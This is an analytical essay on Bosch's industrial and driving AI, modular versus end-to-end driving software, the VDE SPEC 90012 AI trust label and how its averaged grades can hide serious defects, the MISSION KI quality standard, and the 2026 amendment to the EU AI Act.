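Factories are an easier place to start. Bosch (2021) announced that it would connect a BCAI anomaly detection system to more than 800 production lines at about 50 plants that year. The system collects sensor data from machines, detects unusual fluctuations and recommends an action, and an employee decides what to do. Some corrections are automatic, for instance when a drill hole is in the wrong place.

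Bosch reported savings of one to two million euros a year at the pilot plants. At its Hildesheim plant, where staff used the system to find and remove disruptions, production line cycle times fell by 15 percent. Bosch expected a wider digitalization programme, costing 500 million euros, to save about one billion euros by 2025.

The pilot figures are good evidence that the system was useful, although Bosch was reporting on its own product. They provide little evidence about the properties in Peylo's formula. Bosch gave no rate of false alarms or missed faults, and did not report how well the system worked when a sensor drifted or a plant changed its materials. In the same release, Michael Bolle nevertheless described the company's AI as "safe, robust, and explainable".

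A factory is an easier setting for AI than a road. The lighting is constant, the parts are known and the same operation recurs thousands of times a day. A false alarm usually leads only to an inspection, and a later test may still catch a missed fault. Employees have time to ask why the system raised an alarm, so an explanation can help them decide what to do. An automated car encounters situations that nobody has recorded, has fractions of a second to respond and can't always stop safely. The explanation is then mainly for the engineers and investigators who examine the event afterwards.

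Bosch's recent work on driving shows how much data this takes. In August 2025 Bosch and CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, announced that they were extending AI to every part of their joint driving software, from recognizing objects to controlling the brakes. They aimed for Level 2 automation, in which the driver must supervise the car throughout, and Level 3, in which the driver may look away under certain conditions. In July 2026 CARIAD (2026) reported that the work was complete and the alliance had ended. Besides dedicated test cars, the partners had used up to 1,500 vehicles from logistics, leasing and service fleets to record rare situations. Volkswagen plans to start producing its ID.EVERY1 in 2027 with technology from the alliance.

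The 2026 announcement covers only functions up to Level 2 and doesn't include an explanation of what happened to Level 3. The difference matters a lot for safety because at Level 2 an attentive driver can make up for software that misreads a sign, while at Level 3 the software has to handle the situation until the driver takes over.

### Modular software or a single network

The 2025 announcement promised that the AI's decisions would remain "safe, traceable, and explainable". Bosch Mobility, the group's automotive business, says it can achieve this through the structure of the software. These are its arguments and not Peylo's. Bosch's *ADAS end-to-end AI*, a set of sales slides on advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS), compares three designs:

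- In the traditional design, a learned module recognizes objects, and conventional software combines the sensor data and plans the route. Engineers define by hand what the modules pass to each other. Bosch's objection is that this performs poorly in complex situations.
- In the monolithic design, one network turns sensor data into driving decisions. Bosch objects that people can neither interpret nor control it well enough.
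- In Bosch's modular end-to-end design, perception, sensor fusion and planning are separate learned modules. Engineers first train modules individually and then train the whole chain together.

If a car with separate perception and planning modules brakes for a plastic bag, engineers can check whether the perception module mistook the bag for a child, or recognized it correctly and the planning module made the mistake. They then know which module to retrain. With a single network, they have the camera images and the braking command, but very little intermediate output to examine.

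The argument for a single network is that separate modules discard useful information. A perception module that reports a pedestrian as a box with a position and a speed omits that the pedestrian is looking at a phone. Bosch's *AI technologies for ADAS systems* describes boxes and lines without deeper context as a limitation of today's automotive AI. A single network can learn to use anything in the image that helps it drive. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) adds that such systems are simpler and have fewer components, but calls their lack of interpretability a significant challenge.

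Bosch's new design lets modules pass more information to each other, replacing the traditional, manually defined interface with what its slides call an "extended interface learned by AI". This probably recovers some of the lost information, but it also weakens the argument for modules, because engineers can read a box marked "child", while a learned signal may have no meaning that anyone can put into words. Training the whole chain together can make this worse, because the planning module may come to depend on quirks in the perception module's output. Whether Bosch's software is interpretable therefore depends on how much of the exchange engineers can read, which Bosch has not published.

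*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) favours a modular end-to-end design with interpretable interfaces, but predicts that the current practice of approving safety module by module will reach its limits in fully autonomous cars. One difficulty it names is circular reasoning, which can arise if the safety case for one module assumes that a second works, while the case for the second assumes that the first works.

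Making an AI system easier to interpret does not always make it perform worse, as one driving model has shown in simulation. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network whose training pushes its internal features to differ from one another, which makes them easier to interpret. The network also committed notably fewer traffic infractions in the simulator. Bosch promises both interpretability and "superior system performance". To support this, it would have to publish how often its modular software and a comparable single network make serious errors on the same roads, and how often its engineers can trace those errors to a cause.

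## The AI trust label and how it grades a product

In his 2022 slides, Peylo offered an "easy to understand" AI trust label as a way for manufacturers to show customers good evidence about their products. The label gives a product a separate grade from A to G, as on a refrigerator's energy label, for each of several values such as transparency and privacy. Businesses and consumers could then decide how much digital trust they needed.

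The rules behind the grades are in VDE SPEC 90012, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, which VDE published in April 2022. Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022), who both work for VDE, wrote it. The preface lists Peylo and Dirk Slama of the Digital Trust Forum as initiators who helped develop and adopt the document. Peylo therefore endorsed the design, but the wording isn't necessarily his.

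### The consortium and the Digital Trust Forum

Of the seventeen other experts who took part, nine came from BASF, Siemens and SAP, and one from the testing company TÜV Süd. The rest, including ethicists from Tübingen, came from universities, the Steinbeis Institute and the think tank iRights.Lab. Nobody represented consumers, trade unions or public authorities. VDE's rules allow a consortium to write such a document without involving all the interested parties, and VDE did not publish a draft of this one.

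Steinbeis' *The Digital Trust Forum fosters trust in digital solutions* describes Slama's forum as a platform where interest groups worked on users' trust in AI and the IoT. Siemens' *Charter of Trust and Digital Trust Forum join forces for greater cybersecurity* (2022) announced the forum's merger into the Charter of Trust on 16 February, two months before the specification appeared. It also named Tanja Rückert of Bosch as a new member of the Charter's board. The announcement gave supply chain security as the Charter's next main focus and did not mention the label, which VDE continued to promote.

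### From a value to an observable fact

VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. The AI Ethics Impact Group, led by VDE, introduced the method in 2020. A value such as reliability is too abstract to check directly, so the method divides it into criteria. Each criterion has one or more indicators, which are questions. Each question has a set of possible answers, called observables, graded from A (best) to G (worst).

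| Value | Criteria | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Documentation of data; documentation of the system; intelligibility; access for outsiders | 12 |
| Accountability | Records over the life cycle; company liability; human oversight | 11 |
| Privacy | Data processing; protection of personal data; consent and information | 8 |
| Fairness | Fairness in development; working conditions in the supply chain; ecological sustainability | 12 |
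| Reliability | Reliability by design; reliability in operation | 10 |

The five values do not match the four properties Peylo asks of industrial AI. Explainability falls under transparency, while safety, security and robustness mostly share the reliability grade. So a customer who sees a B for reliability can't tell whether the product resists attacks well but copes badly with fog, or the reverse.

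One of the reliability questions is what happens when part of the system fails, for example because dirt covers a lens. The value is reliability, the criterion is reliability in operation, and the indicator, R2.2, is whether a strategy for dealing with failures is in place. The observables are these:

- **A:** redundancy, a fallback such as a safe mode, an alert system, a "black box" log, secure failure, and a way to restore the system.
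- **B:** all of these except restoration.
- **C:** redundancy, fallback, alerts and secure failure, but no log.
- **D:** fallback, alerts and secure failure.
- **E:** fallback and alerts.
- **F:** fallback and a basic alert.
- **G:** none of them.

Suppose the speed-limit camera in a car gets dirty, and the car switches to stored map data, warns the driver, and puts the software into a safe mode that nobody can tamper with. If the car keeps no failure log, the answer is C.

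This is a big improvement on a promise that AI will be "robust", because an inspector can look for the log. But the inspector only checks that the log and the fallback exist. No indicator requires the manufacturer to achieve a particular error rate. The top grades for development quality require live tests, but not good results in those tests. Only one of the 53 indicators has numerical thresholds, which are for the share of renewable energy in the data centres where the developers work.

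### How the grades add up

Chapter 5 of the specification explains how to calculate the grades. An A scores 0, a B scores 1, and so on up to 6 for a G, so lower scores are better. Assessors average the scores of the indicators under a criterion, round the result and turn it back into a letter. They then average the criteria in the same way to get the grade for the value. If a product contains several AI models or data sets, the worst one determines the answer to each question.

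Most questions are ordinary score indicators, but there are exceptions:

- A negative anchor is a necessary condition. If the answer is G, the whole criterion gets a G. Any better answer counts as an ordinary score.
- A positive anchor is a sufficient condition. If the answer is A, the whole criterion gets an A. Any worse answer counts as an ordinary score.
- A skippable indicator drops out of the average if it does not apply to the product.

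A hypothetical industrial robot arm has a camera that stops it when a worker comes close. The camera works well in good light but often misses people in poor light.

| Indicator | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| R1.1 Description of the intended conditions of use | A | 0 |
| R1.2 Suitability of the data | B | 1 |
| R1.3 Quality of development | B | 1 |
| R1.4 Robustness to changing conditions | G | 6 |
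| R1.5 Assessment of risks | A | 0 |
| R1.6 Protection against attacks | A | 0 |
| R1.7 Information about security updates | A | 0 |
| R1.8 Technical documentation | A | 0 |
| R2.1 Monitoring in operation | B | 1 |
| R2.2 Strategy for failures | B | 1 |

1. The eight scores for reliability by design add up to 8. Divided by 8, this gives 1, which is a B.
2. The two scores for reliability in operation add up to 2. Divided by 2, this also gives 1, another B.
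3. The average of the two criteria is 1, so the robot gets a B for reliability.

If R1.4 were a negative anchor, its G would make the grade for reliability by design a G, or 6 points. The average of 6 and 1 is 3.5, which rounds to 4, so the robot's grade for reliability would fall from B to E. It would not fall to G, because anchors have no effect at the level of values.

The published tables, however, mark no negative anchors, not even R1.4. Hallensleben (2023), who led the project at VDE, used the question of whether a product's data have a documented origin as an example of a negative anchor in *Operationalising Trust*, but in the specification that question is an ordinary score indicator. The rule meant to stop good answers from hiding a fatal one therefore never applies.

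The only anchor in the tables is P2.1, a positive anchor for the anonymity of the data. If the robot's developers trained it entirely on computer-generated images, they can justify an A, since the data contain no personal information. They can also justify an A for the next question, whether anyone could extract personal data from the system. If they have done nothing about attacks that try to extract other information, they get a G for that question. The average of 0, 0 and 6 is 2, or a C, but the anchor raises the criterion to an A. This is sensible for workers' privacy, though the manufacturer's trade secrets may still be exposed.

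The rounding rule is also unclear. Assessors should round "to the next integer", which could mean to the nearest whole number or always up. The written example, where 0.5 becomes 1, fits both readings. An average of 1.25 would be a B on the first reading and a C on the second, so two careful assessors could grade the same product differently.

### What averaging hides

Because the two reliability criteria count equally, each of the two questions about operation makes up a quarter of the reliability score before rounding, and each of the eight questions about design makes up a sixteenth. One of the design questions covers protection against attacks. A product with no such protection and an A for everything else would score 0.75 for design, which rounds to 1, and 0 for operation. The average is 0.5, which also rounds to 1, so the product gets a B for reliability. This is odd because Peylo,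 who initiated the label, has said so much about security.

Privacy has a similar problem. One of its three criteria is a single question about whether the organization complies with the EU's data protection law. A company that answers no gets a G on that criterion, but it still gets a C for privacy overall if it gets an A on each of the other two.

Averaging rewards a manufacturer for partial improvements, and five letters are much easier to read than 53 answers. But a good grade can currently hide the defect that a safety engineer would look for first. VDE could fix the worst cases fairly easily by marking a few negative anchors and applying them to values as well as criteria, or by printing the lowest answer next to each average.

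### Whether a good grade means "safe enough"

Even without the averaging, a good grade would not mean that a product is safe enough. Hauschke and Hildebrandt state that the description is independent of the product's risk and sets no minimum requirements. A robot vacuum cleaner and an industrial robot arm can both get a B for reliability, although the arm can kill someone. On the question about risks, a manufacturer earns an A by assessing all the risks and documenting them for customers, however large the risks are.

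Because the grades ignore risk, they can favor a less safe design. Of the five questions on human oversight, only the one for human-on-the-loop systems applies to an emergency brake. To get a C or better on it, the manufacturer has to let customers retrain the system; if only the developer can change the parameters, the grade is D. Retraining may be reasonable when the customer is a carmaker with its own test track, but it would be reckless to let drivers do it.

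The consortium answers that others can set the minimums, and the specification expressly allows companies, users and authorities to do so. Manufacturers still have to do their own risk analysis. Hallensleben calls the acceptable level for an application "a political decision" that each jurisdiction makes differently. This is a good answer for industrial customers and regulators, because a plant manager could refuse any robot with less than an A for R1.4, and an engineers' association has no mandate to decide how much risk the public should bear.

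But the plant manager needs to see the answer to R1.4, because the robot arm would meet a minimum grade of B for reliability as a whole. Consumers are in a worse position, since few know what grade an emergency brake should have, and the label was supposed to spare them that research. Peylo claims in his slides that the standard shows whether a product "can be trusted", but it would be more accurate to say that it helps someone who already knows the risk to ask the right questions.

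### Who assigns the grades

Hallensleben described the planned process for getting the label in a 2022 set of slides, *How standardisation brings AI trustworthiness into practice*. A company would join an "AI Trust Alliance", sign a licence agreement and register its product. It would then either declare the grades itself after an in-house evaluation or hire an approved body to audit the product. Either way, it could use the label, and the product would appear in a database.

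The Digital Trust Label, a different scheme with a confusingly similar name, requires more. Its *Digital Trust Criteria* (2024) are for digital services, and a service gets the label only on the basis of a third-party audit. Experience with environmental labels suggests that this difference matters. *Whitepaper Zertifizierung* (2023), a German paper on certification, cites a study of large online shops in Germany in which only 14 percent of products labelled sustainable had a credible third-party seal. The comparison is somewhat unfair to VDE, because its criteria are public and detailed, but many of the answers depend on internal documents that a competitor or journalist cannot check.

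Suppliers could also grade their components, and the company that builds them into a product could adopt the grades without checking again. This would be convenient for a parts supplier like Bosch. It works for facts such as the origin of training data, which don't change when a camera goes into another car, but much less well for robustness, since a lower mounting position or a tinted windscreen can change the camera's images.

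Many of the criteria are demanding for industry, despite the makeup of the consortium. To get an A, a company must give watchdogs and researchers access to its data sets, possibly under a non-disclosure agreement, and involve marginalized groups in defining fairness. It must also evaluate the working conditions of the people who label its data. The ethicists seem to have had real influence. Industry's interest is easier to see in the consequences of a bad grade, since there are none unless a customer or an authority objects.

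### The plan for a European standard

The European Union's AI Act takes the opposite approach to risk. It bans some uses of AI, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, requires transparency from some others, and leaves most of the rest alone. A high-risk system must meet those requirements to be put on the market, whatever its other merits.

Peylo wrote in October 2022 that the label was becoming a European standard that "will comply with the AI Act". He said that once the EU had accepted it, the label could be an easy way for customers to see whether a product met the law. EU law allows for this through harmonized standards, which the Commission requests and then lists in the EU's Official Journal. If a manufacturer follows one, authorities presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. But the label's scale sets no minimum grades, so it cannot show compliance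 until somebody decides which grade is good enough for which product.

The label's prospects looked good at the time. Hallensleben chaired JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. VDE's *Franco-German alliance develops label for trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI)* (2022) announced that VDE would create a combined label with the French consortium Confiance.ai by 2023, and that the German work was feeding into European standards. In the announcement, Hallensleben predicted that only products with the label would ultimately succeed in the market. In July 2023 his slides still described the AI Trust Alliance as "under construction".

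According to the European Commission, CEN and CENELEC missed the August 2025 deadline for the AI Act standards. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry on the German standards institute's website, lists a July 2026 draft on general requirements for trustworthy AI. The first part of the draft covers logging. The German specification may have influenced the draft, but DIN's summary mentions neither grades nor a label.

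### MISSION KI

The VCIO model has had more success in Germany. In 2023 the government-funded initiative MISSION KI set out to create a seal of approval (VDE, *Newly founded MISSION KI initiative develops seal of approval for artificial intelligence*, 2023). In November 2025 it presented an online testing portal and a voluntary quality standard, which VDE had developed with PwC Germany, two testing organizations and a Fraunhofer research institute (VDE, *Verifiable AI quality*, 2025).

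OECD's *MISSION KI*, an entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, names VDE SPEC 90012 as one of three main sources for the test criteria. The new standard keeps the VCIO structure and shortens the scale to A–D, but it also changes the method in two important ways:

- Before grading anything, the company works out how much protection the application needs. A high need for protection on some criterion means that the product must get an A there. The result is a pass or a fail.
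- The result is valid only for the version that the company assessed. It lapses if the purpose changes, if conditions drift, or if engineers modify the system significantly.

The first change addresses much of the objection about risk. The second fits Peylo's argument about constant change better than his label does. VDE SPEC 90012 includes questions about monitoring and updates but no rule on when a grade expires.

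However, the standard covers only AI below the AI Act's high-risk threshold, so it would probably exclude the robot arm. External checks are optional, and a pass does not show how much risk remains.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendment

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, partly because the standards were late. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has been in force since 27 July. The main dates, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the law firm Reed Smith give them, are now:

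- **2 February 2025:** the first bans on certain uses took effect.
- **2 August 2025:** duties began for providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.
- **2 December 2027:** duties begin for high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and critical infrastructure.
- **2 August 2028:** duties begin for high-risk AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts, toys and medical devices.

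The amendment matters even more to a company like Bosch because it takes machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that legislators feared overlaps between the AI Act and the EU's machinery regulation, so they moved machinery to the part of the Act that leaves the details to sectoral law. Cars were in that part from the start. The Commission still has to write the AI requirements for machinery into the machinery regulation. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety organization, notes that until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those for the AI Act.

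A buyer would therefore learn less about industrial AI from a sign of compliance with the AI Act than Peylo could have expected in 2022. The label would have to match machinery law for the robot arm and vehicle approval rules for the emergency brake.

No product with the label has been found, from Bosch or any other company, and neither has the planned database. VDE's current web page on the subject, *When Does Artificial Intelligence Earn Trust?*, still offers the specification for free but lists no labelled products. It directs companies that want a seal to AIQ, a separate auditing service. Since February 2026, VDE has also offered to help companies assess their products against the MISSION KI standard, as it announced in *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026).
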